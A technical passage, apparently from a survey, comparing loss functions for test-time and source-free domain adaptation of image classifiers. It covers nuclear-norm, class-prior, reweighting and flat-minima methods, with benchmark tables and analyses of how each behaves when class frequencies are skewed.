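Their second change addresses small batches. They built a version of DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, paintings and drawings, with 126 classes of equal size. Even in batches of 126 images, 36.4% of the classes were missing on average and 7.8% appeared three or more times. They therefore store the predictions from earlier batches and compute the norm on all of them together, although only the newest batch contributes a gradient. Combining two or three batches of 36 raised the average accuracy from 68.5% to 68.9%.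 On the same data, entropy minimisation reached 66.9% and the Frobenius norm 68.1%. The nuclear norm led the Frobenius norm by less than one point, even though this dataset has exactly the equal class counts that the nuclear norm favours.

The third change adds a term that shrinks the nuclear norm of the source predictions, so the model is less confident on the source data and fits them less tightly. This raised the Office-Home average from 67.9% to 69.2%. On I2AwA, it raised accuracy on the unseen classes to 49.5% but lowered it on the seen classes from 88.3% to 85.2%. It brought no gain on the balanced version of DomainNet. The term needs source data, so it cannot be used in source-free or test-time adaptation.

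### Losses that balance the classes explicitly

Zhang and colleagues used the square-root result to design cheaper losses in which the strength of the balancing is adjustable. Their class-weighted squares are

(1/K) Σₖ [Σᵢ Aᵢₖ² / (Σᵢ Aᵢₖ)ʳ]

The numerator rewards confidence, and the denominator reduces the contribution of large classes. When predictions are fully confident, each class contributes its count raised to the power 1 − r. Setting r = 0 therefore removes the balancing, and r = 0.5 gives the sum of square roots, up to the factor 1/K. The second loss, normalised squares, divides the sum of the squared probabilities by a measure of how often two different inputs get the same class.

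The baseline in the table is maximum squares, an earlier loss that rewards only confidence. Its figure for Office comes from published results. Zhang and colleagues ran everything else, with r = 0.5 for their own two losses.

| Loss | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum squares | 85.6% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| Nuclear norm | 89.4% | 69.0% | 78.8% |
| Class-weighted squares | 89.6% | 69.9% | 80.3% |
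| Normalised squares | 89.9% | 70.4% | 80.4% |

All three losses that balance the classes did much better than maximum squares, so the balancing matters more than the exact formula. The nuclear norm came last of the three on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Tuning had an effect of similar size. Zhang and colleagues got 69.0% with the nuclear norm on Office-Home, up from the original 67.9%, and attribute the gain to better settings.

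Raising r from 0.5 to 1 strengthened the balancing but lowered average accuracy on Office-Home, from 69.9% to 68.9% for class-weighted squares and from 70.4% to 67.4% for normalised squares. On Art to Clipart, the predicted classes became more even and the individual predictions less confident.

### Use without source data

In the 2021 paper, Cui and colleagues replaced SHOT's diversity term, the entropy of the mean prediction, with the nuclear norm. This is the most direct comparison of the two terms, since the rest of the method and the training environment stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.1% on Office-Home and from 88.6% to 89.1% on Office. These small gains suggest that the choice between the two terms matters little when pseudo-labels also guide training.

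Maximising the nuclear norm can also counter the bias of pseudo-labels towards common classes. *Learning Invariant Representation with Consistency and Diversity for Semi-supervised Source Hypothesis Transfer* (Wang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2021) adapts a source model with a few labelled target images. The method takes pseudo-labels from lightly altered images and trains the model to give the same labels to heavily altered copies. It uses only predictions above a confidence threshold. This filters out many errors but tends to favour the common classes, so the researchers also maximise the nuclear norm to keep the rarer classes in use.

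*Singular Value Penalization and Semantic Data Augmentation for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the largest singular values dominate the sum, so maximising it neglects classes that are hard to tell apart. The paper's method therefore also penalises the variance of the singular values. The average errors on CIFAR-10-C at level 5, with batches of 200 images, were as follows:

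| Loss | Error |
|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 18.6% |
| Nuclear norm | 17.9% |
| Nuclear norm and variance penalty | 17.6% |
| Nuclear norm, variance penalty and entropy minimisation | 17.1% |
| Nuclear norm, variance penalty and feature augmentation | 16.5% |

Feature augmentation, which trains on artificially shifted copies of the features, reached 17.4% on its own, so it accounts for much of the full method's advantage. The variance penalty added only 0.3 points.

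The penalty is also less of a departure from the nuclear norm than it seems. The variance of D numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, which here means

variance = F²/D − (N/D)²

Penalising the variance therefore rewards the nuclear norm a second time and penalises the Frobenius norm, which measures confidence. This shifts weight from confidence to diversity. Entropy minimisation restores the reward for confidence, which may be why adding it reduced the error further.

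### The norm's standing since 2025

Batch nuclear-norm maximisation remains a standard baseline. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reran it alongside other methods on common benchmarks, using a 50-layer network and batches of 16 images. The best result on Office, 91.6%, came from SSRT, which trains a vision transformer to give stable predictions when its internal representations are disturbed. SSRT used a different network, so its lead can't be attributed to the loss. On Office-Home, SSRT reached 72.4% accuracy with batches of four images.

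Some newer methods encourage diversity in other ways. *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration* (2026) uses an entropy computed from the summed predictions of a batch, which is closer to information maximisation. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation by Optimizing Batch-Wise Cosine Similarity* (2026) keeps a single loss term but computes it from the similarity between predictions for neighbouring inputs.

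The nuclear norm has not been the leading loss of its kind since 2022, when both of Zhang and colleagues' alternatives outperformed it with similar or less computation. There is much stronger evidence that it outperforms entropy minimisation than that it performs better or worse than other terms that balance the classes.

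## What if the classes are not equally common?

The diversity term and the nuclear norm both favour equal class shares. As in the nuclear-norm example, if 90% of the target inputs belong to class A and 10% to class B, forcing an even split makes at least 40% of the predictions wrong. In general, if the model assigns a share qₖ of the inputs to class k and the true share is tₖ, then

error rate ≥ ½ Σₖ |qₖ − tₖ|

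On the same data, a completely collapsed model that labels everything A makes only 10% errors.

### The class-prior term

A class-prior term replaces equal shares with any target distribution π. Together with entropy minimisation, the loss is

(1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + λ · KL(p̄‖π)

With a uniform π and λ = 1, this is information maximisation again. How much a wrong target matters depends on the weight λ. Take ten inputs, nine from class A with logits of 1, 1.5, 2 and so on up to 5, and one from class B with a logit of −3. The model starts out with all ten right, and training can change only a shared bias b. The prior term pushes b by

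λ · [log(π_A/π_B) − log(p̄_A/p̄_B)] × average of p(1 − p)

and the entropy push comes on top of that.

| Target π (A/B) | Weight λ | Where b ends up | Inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Keeps growing | 9 of 10 |
| 50/50 | 1 | −0.1 | 10 of 10 |
| 50/50 | 4 | −2.6 | 6 of 10 |
| 90/10 | 4 | 2.0 | 10 of 10 |

When the prior term has a weight of 1, the uniform target does no harm, because the entropy term pushes predictions towards A almost exactly as hard as the target pulls them towards B. At a weight of 4, the predictions split evenly and accuracy drops to 60%, which is worse than collapse. With the correct target, all ten inputs are still classified correctly at that weight. A strong prior term therefore needs an accurate target, while a weak one does less harm when the target is wrong but also gives less protection against collapse.

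### Where the target can come from

**A uniform target** needs no estimation. It is correct for most public benchmarks, which is one reason it does so well in papers.

**The source frequencies** are a list of K numbers that a developer can ship with the model, even when the training data must stay private. They are the right target if only the appearance of the images has changed, but not if the class frequencies have changed too, as when a hospital trains a model on screening patients and then uses it in a specialist clinic.

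**Label-shift estimates** use the model's predictions on the target data to work out how the class frequencies have changed. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, do this in a loop:

1. Start with the source frequencies as the current estimate.
2. For every input, multiply the predicted probability of each class by the current estimate for that class divided by its source frequency, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
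3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

The procedure needs no labels, but it needs predicted probabilities that match how often the model is right. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced black-box shift estimation, which uses predicted classes instead of probabilities. It also needs some held-out labelled source data to measure how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 26% of the patients at a new clinic, the true share q of diseased patients satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26, so q is 20%.

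Both methods assume that each class looks the same as before. A new scanner breaks that assumption, and the error can be large. The model that Nielen and colleagues trained on Hospital 2 scored 98.9% on held-out patches from that hospital but labelled 85% of the patches from Hospital 5 as normal. If we assume it was equally accurate on both classes at Hospital 2, black-box shift estimation would put the share of normal patches at Hospital 5 at 86%, when the true share is 49.6%. Anyone relying on this estimate would mistake the model's bias for a real change in the patients.

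**The model's own average prediction** before adaptation has a similar problem when used as π. The prior term starts at zero and grows as the predicted class shares move away from π, so it keeps the bias from growing but also penalises any correction. At Hospital 5 it would hold the predictions near 85% normal, which limits accuracy to about 65%.

### CAMA's rank-based reference

CAMA, the method of Kang and Guo for vision-language models, tries to estimate the class frequencies without copying the bias. It uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes for each image, since the softmax exaggerates the bias in the probabilities. Before any update, it does the following:

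1. It takes the first few batches, with at least as many images as there are classes (600 images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,024 for ImageNet-C).
2. For each image, it gives the class ranked first a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, then rescales the weights to add up to one. With three classes, these weights are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.
3. It averages the weights over the images, which gives a score sₖ for each class.
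4. It sets πₖ in proportion to (sₖ + 0.05)^0.1 and keeps this reference fixed from then on.

The exponent of 0.1 removes nearly all the differences between classes, so the reference preserves their order but is in practice a uniform target. In a stream that is 90% class A and 10% class B, a perfect model's rank scores would be 0.63 and 0.37, and the reference would be 51/49. Even if the model ranked A first for every image, the reference could not exceed 52/48. With ten or more classes, the most favoured class gets at most about 17% more than the least favoured one.

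Kang and Guo compared it with three other targets on CLIP.

| Target for the mean prediction | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class frequencies | 79.55% | 48.78% | 34.95% |
| Rank-based reference | 79.46% | 48.77% | 34.93% |
| Average prediction | 68.00% | 39.49% | 23.41% |
| Softmax of the average scores | 58.54% | 41.33% | 14.63% |
| No adaptation | 61.16% | 35.79% | 24.52% |

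The model's own averages are poor targets, and on ImageNet-C both left accuracy below that of the unadapted model. CAMA recalculates the weight λ for each target, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the weight rather than the targets.

Despite the tiny gap between the first two rows, the experiment can't show that ranks recover class frequencies that actually differ. These benchmarks are balanced or nearly so, which makes the first row in effect a test of a plain uniform target. That target did at least as well as the rank-based one everywhere.

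### What Theorem 1 rules out

Kang and Guo's Theorem 1 concerns the extreme case in which every image in a batch gets the same prediction p. The mean prediction is then also p, the mutual information is zero, and the loss becomes

H(p) + λ · KL(p‖π) = (λ − 1) Σₖ pₖ log pₖ − λ Σₖ pₖ log πₖ

For λ > 1, the right-hand side equals, up to a constant,

(λ − 1) · KL(p‖p†), where p†ₖ is proportional to πₖ^(λ/(λ − 1))

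The loss therefore has a single minimum, at p = p†. Since π gives every class a positive share, p† does too, so collapse onto one class can't be the optimum. For λ < 1, which includes plain entropy minimisation (λ = 0), the loss is lowest when one class has all the probability. At λ = 1, it is lowest when all the probability is on whichever class has the largest share in π.

The distribution p† is a slightly sharper version of π. CAMA's loss uses p† as the target to compensate for its mutual-information term, which already spreads the predictions. The sharpening makes little difference here because the reference is so close to uniform, and using π instead changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

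The theorem is correct, but the optimum it identifies is a batch in which every image gets the same, almost even prediction, and a model that predicts this way is no more useful than a collapsed one. A second result by Kang and Guo covers batches whose predictions differ. For any λ of at least 1, a batch has a lower loss than every collapsed batch if its mutual information exceeds log(max πₖ / min πₖ). That threshold is at most 0.15 for 10 or 100 classes and 0.13 for 1,000. For three classes it would be 0.09, and the healthy batch of cats, dogs and lorries in the first section exceeds it with a mutual information of 0.49.

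Both results hold whatever the images show, which is a drawback when the classes are skewed. On CIFAR-10-C, the weight λ averaged 4.2. With that weight and the 51/49 reference, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a loss of about 1.5 on a stream that is 90% A and 10% B, while one that confidently mislabels 39% of the inputs as B instead of A has a loss of almost zero.

### CAMA's accuracy on balanced data

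CAMA works very well when its target is right. Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models on three benchmarks, and CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10-C.

| Model | No adaptation | Tent | Best other method | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.2% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| SigLIP | 59.0% | 59.9% | 72.8% | 78.4% |
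| MetaCLIP | 75.9% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 87.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 81.1% | 81.7% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 64.2% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| CLIP RN50 | 35.1% | 12.1% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| CLIP RN101 | 42.5% | 13.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% |

For the first five models, the best method other than CAMA was BATCLIP, which aligns the average image features of each predicted class with the text features. For the last two, it was ClipTTA, which replaces entropy with a contrastive loss over the batch. CAMA was beaten only once, by ClipTTA. CAMA's leads on EVA-CLIP and ConvNeXt-CLIP are under one point, but it beat BATCLIP in all three repeated runs on each model.

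CAMA also prevented collapse. On the corruptions where Tent put 61% to 96% of the images into one class, CAMA put an average of 10% to 13% into its most frequently predicted class, close to the true 10%. It also avoided collapse without resets, reaching 78.9% accuracy on CLIP after being calibrated once and run through all 15 corruptions in a row. On three supervised classifiers without a text encoder, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than Tent.

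Matching the class frequencies explains only part of this. As on the two larger benchmarks, CAMA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell sharply without the mutual-information term, from 79.5% to 65.4%, just above the unadapted model's 61.2%.

### Streams with uneven batches

Kang and Guo did not test a stream whose classes were unequally common overall, although they mention label imbalance in an appendix heading. In their closest experiment, they reordered balanced data so that images of the same class tend to arrive together, which skews individual batches but not the whole stream. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with and without a buffer of 600 earlier images, up to 200 of which are added to each new batch.

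| Method | Mild ordering | With buffer | Strong ordering | With buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATCLIP | 70.0% | 72.1% | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Mint | 69.7% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| ClipTTA | 62.0% | 66.7% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CAMA | 60.8% | 74.6% | 56.0% | 67.2% |

Without the buffer, CAMA went from the best of the four methods to the worst and fell slightly below the unadapted model. The ten-input example suggests that a strong pull towards equal shares would have this effect on skewed batches. But on CIFAR-100-C, CAMA remained the best method even without the buffer, at 48.7% and 46.6%.

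The buffer helps because older images restore the balance that single batches lack. If 90% of the whole stream belonged to one class, the buffer would be as skewed as the batches and could not restore that balance.

### Reweighting by predicted class frequency

Nielen and colleagues take a less direct route. Their method, DSBR, has no term for the mean prediction. It minimises entropy but gives each input a weight that depends on how often the model currently predicts that input's class:

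loss = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / (K · P̂(ŷᵢ))

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted class of input i and P̂ is a running average of the predicted class shares. P̂ starts at 1/K for every class, and after each batch it becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new batch's shares. Importance sampling gives these weights if each predicted class should count as 1/K of the data. At Hospital 5, where the source model predicts 85% normal and 15% tumour, a patch predicted normal gets a weight of 0.59 and a patch predicted tumour gets 3.33, so each predicted class contributes half of the total weight.

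In the earlier example, with three inputs on the A side of the boundary and one on the B side, entropy minimisation pushed the shared bias by +0.082, towards collapse. If weights computed from the batch itself are used, ⅔ for each A-side input and 2 for the B-side input, the push becomes −0.011, nearly the same as the −0.012 from information maximisation.

A perfect, fully confident classifier has zero entropy on every input, so DSBR does not change it even if 90% of its predictions are A. A prior term with a uniform target would still push its predictions towards equal class frequencies. In the example with ten inputs, DSBR moves the bias by less than 0.1 and all ten stay correct, whereas the uniform target with a weight of 4 causes four of them to be misclassified. DSBR does not depend on the right class frequencies the way a prior term does, because it balances the influence of the predicted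 classes rather than their sizes.

On medical images, the method had the highest average gain of those tested. The table shows convolutional networks' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracies on each class. Histopantum contains tissue patches from four kinds of cancer, MammoBench contains mammograms from five collections, and GliomaMRI contains brain scans with three types of tumour. ROID is an earlier method that gives more weight to inputs whose predictions differ from the usual ones.

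| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | ROID | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histopantum | 86.6% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| MammoBench | 59.4% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 62.7% |
| WILDS-Camelyon | 87.4% | 87.9% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| GliomaMRI | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.4% | 44.0% |

DSBR gained an average of 4.2 points over no adaptation, compared with 1.7 for ROID and 0.8 for Tent. Its gain with vision transformers was 2.6 points, and it did slightly worse than no adaptation on the brain scans.

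Balanced accuracy is a reasonable choice in medicine, where missing a rare disease can be harmful. It also suits a method that gives every predicted class equal influence. In the 90/10 case, a classifier that wrongly moves 40% of the inputs from A to B has an accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of 78%, so balanced accuracy can largely hide errors on the common class.

On ImageNet-C at level 5, with images in random order, DSBR raised the accuracy of a group-normalised ResNet-50 from 31.4% to 48.8% and of a vision transformer from 39.8% to 64.4%. But when Nielen and colleagues sorted the stream by class, the transformer reached 42.2% with DSBR, lower than the 53.0% it reached with plain Tent.

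The running average explains this failure. Suppose all 64 images in the first batch show the same class and the model gets 63 of them right. The correct class now looks very common, so the one wrong prediction gets about 40 times the weight of each right one. If the running average keeps 99% of its old value instead of 90%, the ratio drops to about 9. At 99%, the transformer reached 56.2% accuracy on the sorted stream, and the ResNet went from 38.2% to 46.8%. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can deteriorate under such shifts. As in the CAMA experiment, the whole stream was balanced, so this tests uneven batches rather than lasting skew.

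### When some classes never appear

A deployed model often receives inputs from only some of the classes it was trained on. A wildlife camera, for example, may record only a few species for weeks. In *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, then adapted it to noisy images using entropy minimisation like Tent's. With all ten digits in the stream, accuracy rose and stayed high. With only the digit 5 in the stream, accuracy on all ten digits rose at first and then fell, as the features of the other digits moved towards those of the 5.

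They trace the decline to the shared shifts β in the normalisation layers. If one class dominates, every update moves β in the direction that raises that class's score, so the classifier later mislabels digits that were absent during adaptation too.

Their remedy changes the scores before the softmax:

adjusted score of class k = sₖ + τ · log πₖ

The method then minimises the entropy of the adjusted predictions, with τ = 1. It keeps a running estimate of π, in which each new batch has a weight of 90%. Each class's share in a batch is proportional to the square root of how often the model predicts it, so counts of 81 and 9 become shares of 75% and 25%.

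Raising the score of an already common class can slow the drift towards it, because the adjusted prediction is so confident that little entropy remains to reduce. If π is 90/10 and an input has a logit of 1 towards the common class, the adjusted logit is 3.2 and the push towards that class drops from 0.197 to 0.121. Weerasinghe and colleagues instead argue that the added term opposes the drift directly, but in the two-class case both parts of the gradient point the same way.

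The calculation also suggests a risk when some classes are rare but still present. An input of the rare class with a logit of −1 has an adjusted logit of +1.2, so training pushes it towards the common class. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested a case where this can't happen, because some classes were completely absent and the rest were equally common.

For ImageNet-C, they kept 100 of the 1,000 classes and repeated images to make streams of 150,000. Throughout adaptation, they measured accuracy on held-out images from all 1,000 classes. The last two columns give the best accuracy during a run minus the average, so a large number means the model got worse after a good start.

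| Method | Accuracy alone | With logit adjustment | Peak above average, alone | With logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 23.7% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 4.7% |
| EATA | 25.9% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| DeYO | 22.3% | 30.3% | 43.6% | 16.1% |
| SAR | 32.6% | 34.5% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 29.7% | 48.5% | 4.1% |

The unadapted network scored 18.0%. EATA, DeYO and SAR leave out inputs that seem unreliable, and CoTTA trains the model on the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself. Logit adjustment helped all five methods. Among the four that minimise entropy, Tent gained the most. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100-C at corruption level 5, with 10 of 100 classes present, Tent went from 56.7% to 59.6% and SAR from 64.3% to 65.1%. On DomainNet, Tent gained half a point.

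The estimate of π comes from the model's own predictions. These made a poor target for the mean prediction in CAMA, but logit adjustment uses them to weaken the training signal for common classes. A noisy first estimate could still cause collapse in vision transformers, so Weerasinghe and colleagues had to add a warm-up of 100 steps.

Source-free methods face the same situation when the target dataset covers only some of the source classes. In one version of Office-Home, the target images come from 25 of the 65 classes. A diversity term that forced equal shares over all 65 would assign at least 62% of the images to absent classes. SHOT therefore drops its diversity term in this setting, leaving only the entropy and pseudo-label terms in its loss. It also ignores classes to which it assigns very few images.

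In this setting, Liang and colleagues raised accuracy from 62.8% with the source model to 76.8% without pseudo-labels and 79.3% with them. The best earlier method had reached 71.8%. When all 65 classes were present, entropy minimisation without a diversity term had lowered accuracy on this benchmark. The opposite result here makes sense, since concentrating predictions on fewer classes is correct when most classes are missing. But SHOT's user has to know in advance that classes are missing, and may not know this if the data is unlabelled.

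### Several labels per image

Some tasks allow any number of labels per image. A street scene, for example, can contain a car, a person and a traffic sign. Models for these tasks give each class its own yes-or-no probability, and these probabilities don't have to add up to one. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the diversity term in this setting.

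The direct translation computes the entropy of the mean probability separately for each class. This entropy is highest when the probability is 0.5, so the diversity term pushes every class towards appearing in half of the images. In Clipart1k, a collection of drawings with 20 object classes, an image has 1.77 labels on average, and a typical class appears in about 9% of the images. A confident model that satisfied the diversity term would assign an average of ten labels per drawing, and at least 41% of its yes-or-no predictions would be wrong.

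Büyükbaş and colleagues adapted SHOT to five multi-label tasks. They evaluated it by mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the images for each class, regardless of the threshold for predicting that a class is present. UCM and AID contain aerial photographs, VOC contains ordinary photographs, and the last task adds artificial fog to street scenes.

| Source → target | Share of images with a typical class | Source model | SHOT |
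|---|---|---|---|
| UCM → AID | 30% | 52.3% | 53.6% |
| AID → UCM | 19% | 54.2% | 44.7% |
| VOC → Clipart1k | 9% | 39.8% | 45.1% |
| Clipart1k → VOC | 8% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Cityscapes → foggy Cityscapes | 46% | 55.9% | 52.7% |

The gains and losses cancel, so the average is 51.5% with or without adaptation. The wrong target of 0.5 can't be the main reason for the losses, because SHOT gained most on the two tasks where that target is furthest from the truth. Raising the probability of a class equally for all images doesn't change their ranking, so the damage may not show up in this metric. SHOT's pseudo-labels also allow only one class per image, which is a separate problem in this setting.

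MPACT, the method Büyükbaş and colleagues propose, keeps the information-maximisation term even though they consider its target wrong for rare classes. Removing the whole term lowered precision by 1.35 points on VOC → Clipart1k and by 0.23 points in the other direction, so the term still helps. They did not remove the diversity half on its own, so the benefit may come from the half that makes predictions confident.

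## Which defences work without a class-balance term?

Diversity and prior terms pull the predictions towards a particular set of class frequencies, which can do harm if those frequencies are wrong. Other methods set no such target and instead change which inputs the model learns from, how it makes each update, or what the loss rewards.

### Filtering inputs and seeking flat minima

Niu and colleagues based SAR, their 2023 method, on the spike in gradient size that they saw as a model began to collapse. If a few noisy images cause the spike, dropping images with large gradients or capping the gradient could help, but a general threshold is hard to set because normal gradient sizes differ between models and corruptions. In a test on shot noise, low caps barely improved accuracy and high caps still allowed collapse.

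Entropy always lies between 0 and log K, so SAR filters by entropy instead. For each batch it does the following:

1. It leaves out every input whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum (2.76 for 1,000 classes).
2. It computes the entropy gradient for the remaining inputs and moves the weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the entropy fastest.
3. It computes the gradient again at this point.
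4. It goes back to the original weights and takes a descent step with the second gradient.

Steps 2 to 4 steer the model towards flat regions of the loss, where a bad update changes little. SAR also resets the model if its average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. Under Gaussian noise at level 5, the filter left a group-normalised ResNet-50 with only 12,710 of 50,000 images to learn from.

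In 2025, Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a vision transformer, ViT-Base, on ImageNet-C streams sorted by class.

| Method | Average of 15 corruptions | Shot noise | Snow | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9% | 6.7% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Entropy minimisation | 47.3% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| With filter | 53.1% | 35.7% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| With filter and flat minima | 54.5% | 47.6% | 19.7% | 22.1% |
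| With filter, flat minima and reset | 58.2% | 47.6% | 49.1% | 48.3% |

The filter and the search for flat minima solved the problem on shot noise, but on snow and frost most of the gain came from the reset. On a long stream of mixed corruptions, the filter alone raised accuracy from 16.5% to 55.2%. SAR was less reliable on the group-normalised ResNet-50. On class-sorted streams, it made that model less accurate than it was without adaptation for four of the 15 corruptions, including snow, where accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.9%.

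The filter ignores which class the model predicts, so it can remove the inputs that counteract a bias. In the earlier example, four inputs had logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and entropy minimisation pushed their shared bias b towards class A. A filter with an entropy threshold of 0.6 at first excludes only the misclassified third input, which lowers the push from 0.082 to 0.070. But as b grows, the fourth input moves closer to the boundary, and the filter drops it too once its entropy passes 0.6. No remaining input then opposes the drift, and the fourth input crosses into A at the seventh step instead of the tenth.

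### Regularising the features

The 2025 extension, SAR², penalises redundancy among feature dimensions and inequity between classes, both of which rose during collapse. These penalties would push images of the same class apart or be undefined for a batch of one if they were applied to single images. SAR² therefore averages the features of each predicted class into a centroid and applies both penalties to the centroids. If a class is missing from a batch, SAR² uses the centroid stored from earlier batches.

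Inequity is a kind of class-balance term, since it penalises an uneven prediction at the average of the class centroids. Niu and colleagues group it with the diversity term as a "batch-imbalance" penalty. But it counts each class once, however many inputs the class has. In the earlier ten-input example, nine inputs belonged to class A, with an average logit of 3, and one belonged to class B, with a logit of −3. If the decision layer is linear, the average of the two centroids has a logit of 0. The penalty is then zero, so it does not change the correct 90/10 predictions, whereas a strong uniform prior misclassified four of the ten inputs.

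Redundancy doesn't favour any particular class frequencies. It is normally computed after subtracting the mean feature, so adding the same vector to every feature doesn't change it, and it can't detect a shared bias like b.

The same paper contains the most direct comparison with a diversity term. The table combines two of its experiments on ImageNet-C at severity level 5, both with shuffled images.

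| Loss | ResNet-50, group-normalised | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| Redundancy | 49.1% | 52.5% |
| Entropy and diversity | 38.2% | 53.8% |
| Entropy and inequity | 48.9% | 59.3% |
| Entropy and redundancy | 50.7% | 60.9% |

The redundancy term did better than the diversity term on both models, so a defence without a class-balance term can outperform one that has it. On a batch-normalised ResNet-50, however, redundancy alone reached only 32.9%, compared with 42.6% for entropy minimisation.

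The test conditions put the diversity term at a disadvantage because it discourages confident predictions when a batch has far fewer images than there are classes, here 64 against 1,000. This fits the ViT-Base results on fog, where adding the diversity term lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 64.1% and adding inequity raised it to 70.0%. The average feature can have an even prediction while every image has a confident one. The diversity term had no correction for batch size like CAMA's, and Niu and colleagues don't report tuning its weight, so the table shows that a plain diversity term is weak with many classes and small batches, but not which approach is better in general.

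In another experiment, Niu and colleagues trained the ResNet for a few steps on the two feature penalties alone before adapting it to class-sorted images with Gaussian noise. Tent then reached 2.6% accuracy with none of these steps, 16.3% with four and 33.5% with six. Repairing the features beforehand was enough to prevent the collapse, which is stronger evidence that the initial state matters than a correlation between early bias and later failure. But the extra training reduced both redundancy and inequity, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters more.

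### Keeping harder views less certain

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, focus on how abruptly entropy falls. Their method makes each picture harder in steps by hiding the patches to which a vision transformer pays most attention, which usually show the object. On ImageNet-C, hiding more of these patches lowered accuracy and raised entropy. The method uses this order in two losses:

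- The consistency loss trains the prediction for a more heavily masked view to match the prediction for a less masked one.
- The ranking loss applies when the easier view is not more certain than the harder one by at least a margin m. For each pair of views it is max(0, H(easier) − H(harder) + m).

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.8 for the full picture and 0.9 for the masked one. The ranking loss is then 0.1, and it reaches zero once the first entropy has fallen to 0.7. After that, nothing pushes the full picture's entropy lower until the consistency loss has made the masked prediction more certain, so the two predictions gain confidence in turns.

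A collapsed model gives every view the same confident answer, so the two entropies are equal and the ranking loss stays at m, whereas plain entropy minimisation would be at its minimum. But the ranking loss can't pull the model out of a complete collapse, because the gradient of the entropy vanishes when predictions are fully confident. Neither loss depends on class frequencies, so if the full image gets a biased prediction, the model learns to repeat it on the masked views.

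Han and colleagues adapted vision transformers to 15 corruptions in a row without resetting them. The table converts their error rates to accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.2% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 38.8% | 73.1% | 66.8% |
| Tent | 49.0% | 76.5% | 67.9% |
| SAR | 54.8% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Ranked entropy minimisation | 60.8% | 90.6% | 76.6% |
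| Training on the true labels | 64.3% | 93.6% | 83.9% |

On ImageNet-C, pseudo-labels did better than Tent on each of the first nine corruptions, then collapsed on the tenth, with an error of 93.8%. Ranked entropy minimisation completed the whole sequence without collapsing and came within 3.5 points of the result from training on the true labels. It took about twice as long as Tent because each image passes through the network three times.

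The comparison includes no diversity or prior term. It also starts from a stronger source model than the one in the SAR experiments, which had 29.9% accuracy before adaptation, so the figures can't be compared directly. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption has counterexamples, since hiding the object doesn't make every image harder.

### An asymmetric second branch

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts by which a model can lower its entropy without learning anything useful. The model can inflate all its logits, which makes every prediction more confident, or it can align the logits of all inputs with one dominant class. The paper's remedy comes from self-supervised learning, where networks trained to give matching outputs for two versions of an image can also collapse, giving every image the same output.

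ZeroSiam computes the features of an image once and sends them along two branches. The target branch applies the decision layer directly and supplies the model's actual predictions, pʳ. The online branch first passes the features through a small extra layer, the predictor, and produces pᵒ. The loss is

H(pᵒ) + KL(pᵒ‖pʳ) + KL(pʳ‖pᵒ)

Training treats pʳ as a constant, so only the online branch produces gradients. The predictor starts as the identity, so the branches are equal at first and the first update is the same as Tent's. According to Chen and colleagues, the predictor then absorbs the shortcuts because it is simple and learns them quickly. This creates a gap between the branches, which the two divergence terms penalise.

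The formula alone doesn't rule out collapsed solutions as minima of the loss, contrary to the claim made for this design. If both branches give the same class all the probability for every input, the entropy and both divergences are zero. The protection against collapse has to come from the path that training takes.

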